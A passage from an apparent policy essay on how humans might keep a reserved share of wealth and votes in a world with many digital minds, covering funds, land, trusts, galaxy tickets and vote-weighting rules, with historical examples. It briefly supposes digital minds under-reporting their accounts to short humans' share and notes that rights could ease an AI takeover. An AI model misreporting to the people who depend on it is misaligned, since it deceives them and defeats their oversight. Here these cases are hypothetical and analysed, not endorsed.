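A fixed fraction is easy to state but hard to audit. If digital minds keep the accounts and report only half of what they produce, humans owed 10% will receive 5% and may not be able to tell. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that private hardware in general could be audited by a digital inspector that has full access, reports only whether it found a violation, and then discards its memories of everything else. To rely on such an inspector to check the fraction, humans would need to trust it, though they might not be able to build or even understand it.

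Even honest accounts could leave out most of the economy. Patel asked how a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, would show up in GDP. Trammell replied that GDP counts only final consumption and investment goods, so the answer depends on whether the accounts treat the probe as equipment or as a person that owns itself. He thought labour's share, as statisticians usually count it, might even be high in a world full of such probes. If so, 10% of GDP could be a tiny part of everything that exists.

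A fixed amount of money is also harder to compare across time than a fixed fraction. On a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians compute its growth by weighting changes in the amounts of different goods, and no common unit links a year to a much later one in which people buy things that did not exist before. To pay someone $10,000 a year at today's prices, people in 2100 would need a price index that was still meaningful, whereas to pay 10% of output they would need only the prices of 2100.

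The formula for an invested endowment partly avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between r and g. Trammell gave the example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year while the price of robots collapses. The return is then about 10,000% measured in robots, but perhaps ordinary measured in consumption goods. As long as r and g are in the same unit, the choice of unit cancels out.

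### Land, energy and bargaining power

A growing fund makes up for a falling share only if prices rise more slowly than the fund does. If the price of a good grows at rate p, the amount of it that the fund can buy is proportional to exp((r − c − p)t). If the price grows as fast as total wealth, as the price of land or energy might, p equals g and the expression is the same as the one for the human share. In that case, a fund that goes from 10% to 1.35% of total wealth can buy only 13.5% as much land as before, even though it is 1.4 trillion times as large.

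The price of a median American house, $411,000, now buys about 450 acres of pasture in Montana, according to Trammell and Patel's figures. If the money were left uninvested while the price of land doubled ten times, it would buy less than half an acre.

Only about 5% of world income goes to natural resources today, and Trammell and Patel think the figure may stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually cover the world. The danger for humans would therefore come late, after they had lost most of their share.

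They could avoid it by holding land and energy sources directly. When a total cannot grow, a fixed fraction of it is also a fixed amount, so a tenth of the Earth's land remains a tenth however rich the digital minds become. Such a claim hardly discourages production either, since the supply of land doesn't depend on who owns it. Bostrom and Shulman's 10% covers natural resources as well as wealth, so part of it already has this property. The drawback is a low income at first. If resources earn 5% of world income, a tenth of them brings in 0.5%, and that share rises towards 10% only as resources become the bottleneck.

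Bargaining power depends on relative size even more directly. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly outgrow the others and leave them powerless in a conflict. It might prefer to outgrow its rivals before threatening them, since coercion would then take little effort. If humans slip from 10% of wealth to 1.35%, the other side goes from having nine times as much as they do to 73 times. Humans would still be very rich, but they would be much less able to stop anyone from taking what they have.

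### What human population growth does to each portion

If humans hold a fixed fraction f and the human population is N(t), each person's share is f / N(t). If the population grows by 1% a year, that share falls by 63% in a century. This would barely affect incomes in an economy growing at 30% a year, but if the amount of land is fixed, each person would have 63% less of it.

The effect on families could be larger. At present, parents with many children leave less to each child and can spend less on each one's education. Trammell and Patel observe that if policy capped inequality in an automated world, this disadvantage of having many children would disappear, and the future could belong to whoever had the most. Dividing a human fraction equally among all people would have the same effect. Suppose 1% of humans belong to a community that grows by 3% a year while the rest of the human population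 stays constant. The community would receive 17% of the human share after a century and 80% after two. Dividing each person's portion among their own descendants would prevent this, but people born into large families would get less through no fault of their own.

With Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth for each person, human births would reduce the digital minds' share instead. If the human population grew by 1% a year, the total human share would reach 10% of everything after about 940 years. Digital minds would then have a reason to want limits on human reproduction, just as humans now have a reason to want limits on copying.

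### Combining the forms

Combining a guaranteed minimum with a small fraction of output offsets some of the weaknesses of each. Suppose humans together receive either $10,000 per person a year at today's prices or 0.01% of output, whichever is larger. For 8.3 billion people, the minimum costs $83 trillion a year. The fraction overtakes it when output is about 7,500 times today's, which takes 30 years at 30% growth. Until then, humans would live on the minimum and their own earnings, and afterwards they would gain from further growth. If the fraction were 10%, it would overtake the minimum after about seven years.

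The minimum would be difficult to provide at the start, because 83 trillion dollars is three quarters of what the world now produces. It would have to begin much lower and rise as the economy grew, which is tolerable as long as most people still have wages.

Stating the minimum as a set amount of energy, food, water and living space for each person would avoid the need for a price index. Humans could check whether they were getting these amounts without seeing anyone's accounts. Ten times the energy that humanity now uses would be about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

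Neither the minimum nor a fraction of 0.01% gives humans much bargaining power. To gain more, they could hold an invested endowment and ask digital minds to top it up whenever its share of wealth slipped. If the endowment held 10% of total wealth, returns and growth were both 30% a year, and humans spent 2% of the endowment each year, the top-up would be 0.2% of total wealth a year, or about 0.7% of output. The top-up would be this small because humans would reinvest nearly everything the endowment earned, and it would have to grow if they reinvested less.

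Trammell and Patel also discuss a minimum rate of spending for everyone, which would stop the keenest savers from outgrowing the rest. If every owner had to spend at least 2% of their wealth each year, growth would fall to 28%, and a human fund that spent 2% would keep its share without top-ups. But they expect some owners to "spend" on research and other things that are close to investment. Digital minds could do the same by spending their 2% on copies of themselves. If a high minimum applied to humans alone, they would lose almost all of their share. A fund that had to pay out 5% a year, as American foundations do, would fall from 10% of the total to 0.07% in a century.

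## What is set aside and who holds it

A human share of 10% could be a tenth of the land, a tenth of every company or a tenth of each year's tax receipts. The choice matters because an asset can lose nearly all its value while humans still fully own it.

### Territory and the land tax

The simplest arrangement is a partition, which gives each population its own territory. Humans might keep the Earth while digital minds take most of space. Neither side would need to audit the other's economy, and humans would keep the air, water and soil that their bodies depend on. Humans could still become much richer, since they now use so little of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

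The Earth, however, catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so humans would have about 10^-30 of the energy from all reachable stars, compared with 10^-4 under policy C. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that so small a share would stop people from ever growing to the level of the strongest AIs, and would limit how long they could live as resources ran out everywhere in the very distant future.

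A partition that reserves the Earth for humans would have to cover sunlight and orbits as well as ground, because digital minds could darken the planet by filling the space between it and the Sun with solar collectors. Nobody yet owns the rest of the solar system, and *How to make the future better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the possibility of someone seizing it as a main reason to care about space governance.

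Where humans and digital minds live under one government, a land tax that treats both exactly alike could still take the value of humans' land without anyone seizing the land. Assessors often value land by what it could earn in its most profitable use, even if the occupant uses it for something else. Solar panels covering a sunny 500-square-metre house plot would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, enough for some 90 digital minds at 220 watts each. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth $35,000 a year. If the government taxed away the land's full rental value, the family living there would owe that sum, less the cost of the panels, and would have to sell if they had no wages.

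Lower rates also do damage. If a plot earns rent R a year, investors want a return i, and the government charges a fraction t of the land's price each year, then

price = R / (i + t)

With i at 5%, untaxed land is worth 20 years' rent. A 5% tax halves that, and a 45% tax leaves two years' rent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that land on Earth will soar in value if people spread through space, because nobody can make more of it. That would make human landowners rich on paper but also raise their tax bills.

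### Resources, companies, taxes and computers

Rights to minerals, water or energy can bring in royalties without human work, and they would be most valuable later, when resources become the main constraint. But a particular metal loses its value if someone finds a substitute or starts mining asteroids. A claim to energy is safer than a claim to any one metal, since every kind of mind needs energy. An owner of mineral rights who cannot extract the ore also depends on those who can. If one group of digital firms ran all the mines and refineries, it could offer humans almost nothing for the ore, because nobody else would buy it.

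Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that shareholders receive their dividends wherever a firm moves, whereas a government can tax only the firms that do business in its territory. But whoever runs the firm could dilute human shareholders' holdings by issuing new shares to themselves for less than the shares are worth. If they increased the number of shares by 5% a year and paid nothing for them, a 10% holding would shrink to 0.9% in 50 years. They could also pay inflated fees to another company in which humans owned nothing, to shift the profits there. Human shareholders could stop this only if their shares carried enough votes and they understood the accounts.

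A claim on tax revenue requires no skill from the people who receive it, and no one can lose it through a bad investment, but it depends on each year's budget. Alaska's Permanent Fund invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The state's constitution protects the principal but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, although the fund had lost nothing, and the state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. A government could also let payments lag behind prices, or define taxable income so narrowly that most of the economy went untaxed.

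Computing capacity is what a digital population needs most, apart from energy. Humans who owned some could rent it out, run their own AI advisers, or eventually run emulations of themselves. But chips age quickly, and if they depreciate by 30% a year, they keep less than 3% of their value after ten years. A right to a fixed fraction of all computing capacity would avoid this, though someone would have to keep a register of every computer. Bostrom and Shulman add that a cyberattack can transfer hardware to the attacker intact, which makes attacking more tempting. A supplier could also make the chips useless by withholding the software they need.

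A mixture of these assets is safer than any one of them because they fail in different ways. Humans would need at least untaxed land to live on and an energy source they control. Company shares could then give them part of the growth elsewhere.

### How much control people get

Bostrom and Shulman do not explain how to keep their 10% broadly distributed among humans. A tenth of present world output is $11 trillion a year, or about $1,300 a person. If 1% of humans received 99% of it, everyone else would get about $13 a year, even if digital minds took none of it.

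Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control ordinary people would have over capital. They use "AGI" to mean human-level AI with full robotics.

| Arrangement | What each person receives | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | The owners, within the law |
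| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets | Each citizen |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that its owner can shut down | Each citizen, physically |

Another option is universal basic services, under which the state would provide necessities such as food and housing directly. This would affect what people receive more than who controls the capital.

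The case for control draws on the history of strikes. Industrial workers had leverage because their employers needed them, and this may partly explain why democracy and welfare states spread. Strikes will achieve nothing once robots do all the work, but kill switches would give people similar leverage by letting them shut the machines down. Trammell and Ho offer kill switches mainly as a limiting case and acknowledge immense risks, such as a hacker using them to destroy what humans live on.

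Trammell and Ho note that every developed country supports elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour it does not value highly, and that such transfers could continue forever. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because most taxpayers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, while few digital minds would expect to become biological humans.

People could use a cash income to buy capital, so it is not obvious that the state should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might. First, people may save too little or invest badly. Second, widely held capital protects an owner's neighbours, since a few very rich owners of self-replicating drones could dominate everyone else. Third, a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than small savers and can vote its shares as a block. The second reason favours spreading capital among individuals,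 while the third favours pooling it.

If each human holds a share separately, nobody can take over the whole by capturing one institution. But small shareholders rarely organise, and some will sell. A state can organise, but it acts for its electorate, so a national fund would stop being a human fund once most voters were digital. Dividing the human share among states in proportion to their present output would also be unequal, since an American would get six or seven times the world average and an Indian about a fifth of it.

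A single trust for all humans could pay everyone equally and exclude digital beneficiaries. But a few trustees would control all its assets, and others could bribe, deceive or threaten them. Several independent trusts, with every human holding an equal claim on each, would reduce that risk while keeping most of the advantages of size.

### The Alaska Native settlement of 1971

The United States has tried something like this on a small scale. After companies found oil at Prudhoe Bay in 1968, they needed clear title to land for a pipeline, but Alaska Natives had unresolved claims to most of the state. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act, which became law on 18 December 1971, extinguished those claims, along with aboriginal hunting and fishing rights. In return, Alaska Natives received about 44 million acres, or 12% of Alaska, and $962.5 million, more than half of it from a royalty on minerals.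 Roughly 80,000 people enrolled, so the settlement averaged about 550 acres and $12,000 per person.

Individuals received little of this directly. Congress put the land and most of the money into twelve regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, got money but no land. To enrol, a person had to be alive on the day the act became law and generally had to be a United States citizen with at least one quarter Native ancestry. Each enrolled person received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most also received shares in a village corporation. Because some regions had far richer deposits than others, each regional corporation had to divide 70% of its timber and mineral revenue among all twelve.

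Congress barred shareholders from selling their shares for twenty years, though heirs could inherit them. From December 1991, owners would have been free to sell to anyone. The exemption of undeveloped land from local property tax was also temporary. As the deadline approached, many Alaska Natives feared that outsiders would buy up the corporations and their land, or that the corporations would lose the land to tax collectors and creditors. The fear was reasonable, since several corporations had done badly and one, Bering Straits, had gone bankrupt.

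Congress therefore amended the act in a law signed in February 1988. The ban on sales now continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and no regional corporation has opened its shares to general sale. Undeveloped land remains exempt from property tax, and most creditors cannot seize it. Corporations may also issue shares to Natives born after the 1971 date, if existing shareholders agree, and may make these shares expire when the holder dies. Several regional corporations, including Arctic Slope, NANA and Doyon, have admitted younger people this way, but others have not.

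Every Alaska Native under 54 was born too late for the original shares. Where a corporation has not admitted them, they own part of it only if someone has given or left them shares. Existing shareholders have a financial reason not to admit them, because doubling the number of shares halves each share's dividend. The land has stayed largely in Native ownership, but a growing proportion of Alaska Natives have had no direct stake in it.

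The settlement also offers some evidence for collective, unsaleable land. Under the earlier General Allotment Act of 1887, the federal government divided many reservations into individual plots, most of which eventually became saleable and taxable. By 1934 the owners had lost about 27 million acres, roughly two thirds of what they had received, through sales, fraud and unpaid taxes. The settlement's corporation that had money but no land also fared badly, and Alaska dissolved it in 2013.

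The Alaska Native settlement differs from a human share in several ways. Alaska Natives were paid for giving up claims to a much larger territory, while a human share would come from resources that humans already control or that nobody owns. Their corporations could hire people whose labor had economic value, and many later profited from preferences in federal contracting, which humans in an automated economy might not have. Most importantly, Congress was willing to fix the settlement and had sixteen years to do it. Humans who discovered a flaw in their own settlement might have to ask a digital majority to fix it, and they would have much less time if the digital population doubled every month.

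### What happens when a holder dies

Inheritance can concentrate shares even if nobody can sell them. Suppose everyone starts with one share and leaves it to their children, and people marry into families like their own. In a line where every couple has one child, each generation holds twice as much as the last, and after five generations the heir has 32 shares. That is 243 times as much as an heir in a line where every couple has three children, who has 0.13 of a share.

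Reversion prevents this by returning each share to a common pool at death, so that the trust can give it to a newborn. If births outnumber deaths, the trust must either shrink everyone's share or make new people wait. If medicine stops people dying of ageing, almost no shares will revert. Astral Codex Ten describes a population of 100 billion a thousand years after superintelligence arrives, including eight billion people who are alive today. If shares were reassigned only at death, those eight billion would still hold nearly everything.

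A trust that pays dividends can solve the problem by dividing each year's income among whoever is alive. Redividing gardens and factories every year would be harder. Dividends also stop one generation from spending the principal and leaving less for everyone born later. But people who receive only dividends have no vote over the capital and nothing to fall back on if the trustees stop paying.

Inequality can return through savings as well. In one of Astral Codex Ten's examples, everyone gets $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who saves half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything has the next $50,000. People born centuries later would start even further behind. A reserved share with equal dividends guarantees everyone a minimum income but does not limit these differences. Limiting them would require taxes on rich humans,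 and Astral Codex Ten calls it fairly likely that voters would demand such taxes once the rich were an unemployed, immortal elite with no economic function.

### Selling a claim on a galaxy

A dispute in 2026 was about whether people should be free to sell their share of the future. The AI Futures Project calls its scenario *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Even so, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

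Most people therefore live on a "citizen's dividend". As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the government pegs it to computing power because most other prices have collapsed. Adjusted for the fall in prices, it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend is a claim on revenue that grows with the digital economy's main input, so it avoids the risk of lagging behind growth.

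The plans for space are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. The AI Futures Project kept them out of the main text because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Everybody gets a ticket to some of the resources of space, which a reader commenting on *AI 2040* estimated at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or nearly half a galaxy. To protect these holdings, the supplement suggests that every colonising probe might carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Humans as a group would be extraordinarily secure if property rights last, an assumption that the essay *On owning galaxies* ridicules.

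*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the tickets can be sold, so people who were rich before AGI could use their assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. The critic compares this with Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

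How far sales would concentrate ownership depends on the price. The reader who estimated the size of a ticket doubted that there was enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Suppose all the tickets together are worth V times all other human wealth. The richest 1% own roughly two fifths of that other wealth, so if they spent everything they could buy 0.4 / V of the tickets. That is 4% if V is 10, 40% if V is 1, and every ticket if V is 0.4 or less. The Russian case suggests that prices may start low, when people need money and cannot judge what they are selling. Early buyers could also borrow against their tickets to buy more.

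The critic thinks lifespans are at stake, not luxuries. A thousand galaxies have about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a person alive about a thousand times as long. The critic concedes that the owner of one galaxy would still live for an extremely long time, so the comparison with people who die today for lack of medicine seems strained. The argument about power is stronger. One commenter warned that the rich would use their property to get laws passed in their favour, and Trammell and Ho worry similarly about concentrated capital.

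Astral Codex Ten takes a more relaxed view of the outcome, suggesting that with about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, each billionaire might rule a separate world and have to attract residents by offering them a good life. But such competition would help residents only if they were free to leave and had somewhere to go.

Expectations about how resources will be divided could do harm before the division happens. The critic argues that if people believe they will keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they will take reckless bets and resist safety measures that delay their gains. The supplement acknowledges the danger of people maneuvering for advantage, but the critic thinks that saleable tickets encourage it. The critic also expects people to game a proposal to reserve 10% of resources for those who behaved altruistically.

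The supplement proposes a waiting period before anyone can sell. The critic would ban sales altogether, along with loans secured on a ticket and thousand-year leases, and points out that American law already prevents people from signing away Social Security benefits and most pension rights. A ban would stop people from trading half a galaxy for a better life on Earth, even if they would much prefer the latter. Letting people sell each year's income, but never the title, would remove most of this problem.

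Enforcing such a ban over interstellar distances would depend on the nightwatchmen's instructions. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the nightwatchmen could enforce voluntary contracts between star systems, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. Unless instructed otherwise, they would enforce a thousand-year lease like any other contract. A tax on a galaxy's potential output could also force out an owner who had left the galaxy empty, as a land tax could force a family out of its house.

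The critic also proposes leaving most of space unallocated. People would now divide only what lies within 1,000 light-years, which contains very roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Competitions or civic processes would later assign each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick. The supplement suggests a similar schedule, distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Later rounds would give people born after AGI a chance at a share and let each generation correct earlier mistakes.

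Later rounds would also reopen the problem of copying. A commenter pointed out that people could clone themselves to win a later round, and the critic replied that clones might count as one entity. But if the later rounds were open to all minds, counting clones as one entity would not stop a large population of distinct digital minds from taking nearly everything. A permanent division protects humans from this, but it also locks in the inequalities among them.

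The two aims are compatible if different rules govern them. Humans and digital minds could agree once on the total human share, while humans kept the right to redivide it among themselves as people died and were born. That agreement would not determine which humans got what, so poorer humans would have to win their part from richer ones.

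## Reserved votes, vetoes and constitutional clauses

Whoever controls legislation controls tax and property law, so humans could keep legal title to everything they own and still lose most of its value. Suppose humans own 10% of all wealth, and 8 billion of them share a legislature with 800 billion digital minds. The legislature taxes everyone's wealth at 3% a year and divides the revenue equally among all residents. The law treats everyone alike, but humans pay 10% of the tax and receive only 0.99% of the revenue, which is their share of the population. If all owners otherwise save and earn at the same rates, the human share of wealth falls to 3% after 50 years and to 1.4% after a century.

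The US Supreme Court has called the vote "preservative of other basic civil and political rights", a phrase Wright quotes in *The Constitutional Rights of Advanced Robots (and of Human Beings)* (2019). Wright considers the suggestion that robots would not need votes because the humans who make and use them would protect their interests, and notes that people once said much the same about women. By the same reasoning, humans would be unwise to give up their influence on the assumption that digital voters will look after them.

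As of 2026, no country lets AI systems vote. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, and a dozen US states have considered such bills since 2022, according to *Artificial Persons* (2026), a philosophy paper on whether an AI could qualify as a person. A Missouri bill would also stop AI from owning property, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). These laws and bills are ordinary legislation, so a later legislature could reverse them by a simple majority.

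Denying digital minds the vote is the simplest way to reserve influence for humans, but it would be hard to justify once such minds resembled ours. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an adult human's. Emma has to obey the law but cannot vote or own property. She is also not allowed to develop political views, because her maker wants an apolitical product. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement.

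A society could instead give digital minds property rights but not the vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power. The rest of this section assumes that they can vote.

### Four devices

- **A fixed percentage.** Humans together cast, say, 10% or 40% of the votes, however many digital minds there are.
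- **A double majority.** A law needs a majority among humans and a majority among digital minds. A separate human chamber has the same effect if every law must pass both chambers.
- **A limited veto.** Everyone has an equal vote, but any law that affects the reserved human share also needs a majority among humans.
- **Vote-splitting.** People who copy themselves must divide their one vote among the copies, so copying creates no new votes.

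The table shows how each device would work with 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital voters. It assumes that everyone votes, that all humans vote the same way, and that an ordinary law needs a simple majority.

| Rule | Human part of the vote | What humans can block alone | Digital voters humans need to pass a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 0.99% | Nothing | 396 billion |
| Fixed 10% | 10% | Only measures that need over 90% | 356 billion |
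| Fixed 40% | 40% | Only measures that need over 60% | 133 billion |
| Double majority | Counted separately | Every law | 400 billion |
| Limited veto | 0.99% on other matters | Laws affecting the reserved share | 396 billion |
| Vote-splitting, 1 million originals | 99.99% | Every law | None |
| Vote-splitting, 800 billion originals | 0.99% | Nothing | 396 billion |

Even with 40% of the votes, humans could not block an ordinary tax law, because digital minds would have the other 60%. Humans could block a constitutional amendment that needed two thirds, but it would pass if one human in six sided with the digital minds. With 10% of the votes, humans could protect a clause only by requiring more than 90% to change it, which would make mistakes in the clause almost impossible to correct.

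On the other hand, reserving 40% of the vote for humans would give them a lot of power to impose laws, because they would need the support of only one digital voter in six. Humans and those 133 billion allies, about 17% of all voters, could outvote the remaining 667 billion digital minds. A fixed percentage therefore gives humans a strong say in how digital minds live but doesn't secure human property.

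Under a double majority, which requires majorities of both humans and digital minds, humans can block any law but can't pass one without 400 billion digital votes. This protects them only while existing law is good for them. Digital minds could still end any human income that needs a yearly budget vote, as Alaska's dividend does, by voting against it. A veto is therefore worth little unless it protects payments that continue and grow automatically.

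The limited veto interferes least with digital minds, but somebody has to decide which laws affect the human share. The 3% wealth tax in the opening example applies to everyone, so digital minds could argue that it doesn't specifically affect humans. The veto may cover very little if digital minds appoint the judges, while humans can stretch it to cover almost everything if they decide for themselves. In Northern Ireland's assembly, 30 members could sign a "petition of concern", which made a measure depend on support from both unionists and nationalists. Its designers meant to protect each community from the other, but in 2015 unionists used it to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted in favour.

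### One vote among many copies

With vote-splitting, the number that matters is how many distinct originals the digital population comes from. If H is the number of humans who have not copied themselves and L is the number of digital originals, then

human share of the vote = H / (H + L)

If one million originals account for all 800 billion digital minds, each digital mind has 1/800,000 of a vote, and humans can govern without any digital votes. If there are 8 billion originals, humans and digital minds have equal voting power. If every digital mind is an original, vote-splitting does nothing for humans. It stops people from winning elections by duplicating themselves, but a company could still design billions of slightly different minds that all supported the same party.

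Shulman and Bostrom propose testing rules such as vote-splitting by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. Vote-splitting passes easily, since few people would let a billionaire win an election by paying for a million duplicates. Bostrom and Shulman add that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if they had the same moral status as everyone else, so that nobody would gain by making them.

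The alternative is to restrict copying. In *robot rights rule* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo asks which right we should take from a sentient machine, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate".

Wright points out that anyone who had children to win an election would have to wait eighteen years for them to vote. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among emulated people, one commenter suggests a similar waiting period for copies, so that they have time to diverge from the original. Another replies that people could design copies not to diverge. Even if the copies did diverge, a waiting period would only delay the problem. A mind that made 800 billion copies today would supply nearly the whole electorate when the period ended.

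A rule that never gives copies full votes is unfair to those that want separate lives. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a mind that is one person on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday. If each copy had a vote, the mind could gain votes by dividing just before an election. If all thousand shared one vote, those that wanted to stay separate would have almost no influence unless they merged again, which for them might resemble dying. Two copies that have lived apart for fifty years seem to have no more reason to share a vote than identical twins do.

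Deleting copies raises another problem. If a deleted copy's share of the vote goes to the others, each of them gains influence whenever another is deleted. If the share lapses, a person who made 999 copies and then lost them all would have a thousandth of a vote for the rest of their life.

Vote-splitting also requires a record of every digital mind's ancestry. Caviola and Saad list complications in counting digital minds: several instances of one program may run in parallel, minds may merge or erase memories, and dormant copies may wake only occasionally. *Ideas wanted* adds speed, since a four-year term lasts 40 subjective years for a mind running ten times as fast as a human. If votes reflected subjective time, the human share in the example would fall from 0.99% to 0.1%. A fixed percentage or a double majority avoids these difficulties for humans because it depends only on knowing who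 is human. A miscount of digital minds would affect only how they divided their own votes.

### Ford's Class B shares

The Ford Motor Company has reserved a fixed percentage of votes for the Ford family's Class B shares since it first sold shares to the public in 1956. The family holds about 71 million Class B shares, and other investors hold roughly 3.9 billion ordinary shares. Class B shares make up less than 2% of all shares but carry 40% of the votes, however many ordinary shares the company issues.

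The weight of each protected vote adjusts to keep the percentage constant. If a protected group of size H has a fraction f of the votes and everyone else numbers D, then

weight of one protected vote = f / (1 − f) × D / H

Each Ford Class B share carries about as many votes as 37 ordinary shares. If 8 billion humans held 40% of the votes and 800 billion digital minds held the rest, each human vote would count as much as about 67 digital votes. If the digital population then grew a hundredfold and the human share stayed at 40%, that figure would rise to about 6,700.

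Issuing new ordinary shares does not reduce the Ford family's 40% of the vote, but selling Class B shares could, because they generally become ordinary shares when they leave the family. Ford's certificate of incorporation keeps the percentage at 40% only while at least 60,749,880 Class B shares remain. Below that number, it drops to 30%. Below 33,749,932, each Class B share has one vote, which would leave the family with under 1%. A human share with similar thresholds could collapse if enough people copied themselves and so left the protected class.

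Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal has typically won about a third of the total vote, which implies that most of the ordinary votes were in favour. The family can defeat it partly because many small shareholders never vote. If only 70% of the ordinary shares take part, the family's 40% becomes 49% of the votes cast. Digital minds might all vote, so a 40% share reserved for humans would give them less control than it gives the family.

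This resentment has stayed mild for nearly seventy years, probably because investors know the terms when they buy and can sell whenever they like. Digital minds would be subject to the arrangement from the start and might be unable to leave it.

### Equal votes in the Senate

Each American state has two senators, whatever its population. Under Article V of the US Constitution, most provisions can change if two thirds of each house of Congress and three quarters of the states agree, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. This is a strong form of entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law.

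States have had equal representation in the US Senate since 1789, even though their populations have become much more unequal. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, and California now has about 68 times as many as Wyoming. Many Americans resent this, but they have never come close to ending the rule. One reason may be that the small states don't all vote the same way. Another is that a Californian can move to Wyoming, whereas a digital mind could not easily become a biological human.

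Article V of the US Constitution guarantees each state as many senators as any other state, but not a fixed share of the Senate. As new states joined, the share held by each of the original thirteen fell from 7.7% to 2%. Congress can admit new states by ordinary law. In 1889 it admitted Dakota Territory as two states instead of one, partly because Republicans wanted the extra senators. A constitution that treated humanity as one state with two senators would protect humans very little if digital minds could keep founding states.

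Lawyers disagree about whether Congress and the states could first repeal the guarantee of equal votes in the Senate by an ordinary amendment and then take away a state's vote. Congress and the states could probably leave every state its equal vote but transfer the Senate's powers to the House. A clause reserving votes for humans would therefore have to protect itself from repeal and protect the powers and membership rules of the chamber where those votes are cast.

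Even a rule that requires consent to any change might not be enough. The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States before the Constitution, required all thirteen states to agree to any change. The framers of the Constitution ignored this and declared that nine would be sufficient. When the new government began work in 1789, North Carolina and Rhode Island had still not agreed.

### Lebanon's fixed seats

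In the 1940s Lebanon gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five it gave Muslims, counting the Druze with the Muslims. The last official census, in 1932, had found a small Christian majority. By the 1970s Muslims were probably the majority, but Christians still had 54 seats to the Muslims' 45.

Lebanon's civil war lasted from 1975 to 1990. Many Muslims resented the ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament and the powers of the presidency, which by convention belonged to a Maronite Christian. Other causes included the presence of armed Palestinian groups, deep poverty in some regions, and rivalries between militias. Syria and Israel both intervened. Nobody knows whether a fairer ratio would have prevented the war.

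Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of parliamentary seats and moved much of the president's power to the cabinet. It also set the goal of abolishing religious quotas but gave no deadline, and the quotas remain. Christians now hold half the seats but, by most estimates, make up about a third of the population.

Lebanon's fixed seats have made any count of the population politically dangerous, so the country has gone more than ninety years without an official census. They also give Christian politicians a reason to oppose citizenship for Palestinian refugees, most of whom are Sunni Muslims. Humans with a fixed share of votes would have less reason to fear a census, because nobody would have claimed that their share matched their numbers. But their share would be far more disproportionate. Lebanese Christians have about one and a half times their proportional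 share of seats, while humans with 40% of the votes in the example would have forty times their proportional share.

### Is a permanent veto undemocratic?

A permanent veto for less than 1% of the electorate looks undemocratic, but defenders can reply that constitutions already protect minorities. Bills of rights stop ordinary majorities from overriding freedom of religion, and the thirteen smallest American states, with about 4% of the population, could together block any constitutional amendment.

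This reply works better for some safeguards than for others. Freedom of religion protects ten believers as fully as ten million, but neither group can use it to stop the government from building a road. A veto limited to the reserved share is similar. It mostly lets humans protect what they already have, so its justification does not depend on how many humans there are.

A double majority on every law is much harder to defend. Just over 4 billion humans, half a percent of all voters, could block a law that everyone else wanted, and each human could overrule more people as the human fraction shrank. If digital minds tried to ban the torture of digital minds, humans could withhold consent until they received more land.

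Even a limited veto seems less like protection for the weak if the humans who hold it are very rich. Britain's House of Lords was a small group of mostly hereditary landowners with a veto over legislation. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later it lost its veto over money bills, after the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote those who opposed the change. Humans who held 0.01% of the world's wealth would be less likely to provoke a campaign against their veto than humans who held 10%. Humans with a veto would also need to stop anyone else from adding members to their chamber.

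A constitution can protect something unjust. Until 1808, Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Humans with a veto would still have to justify what it protected.

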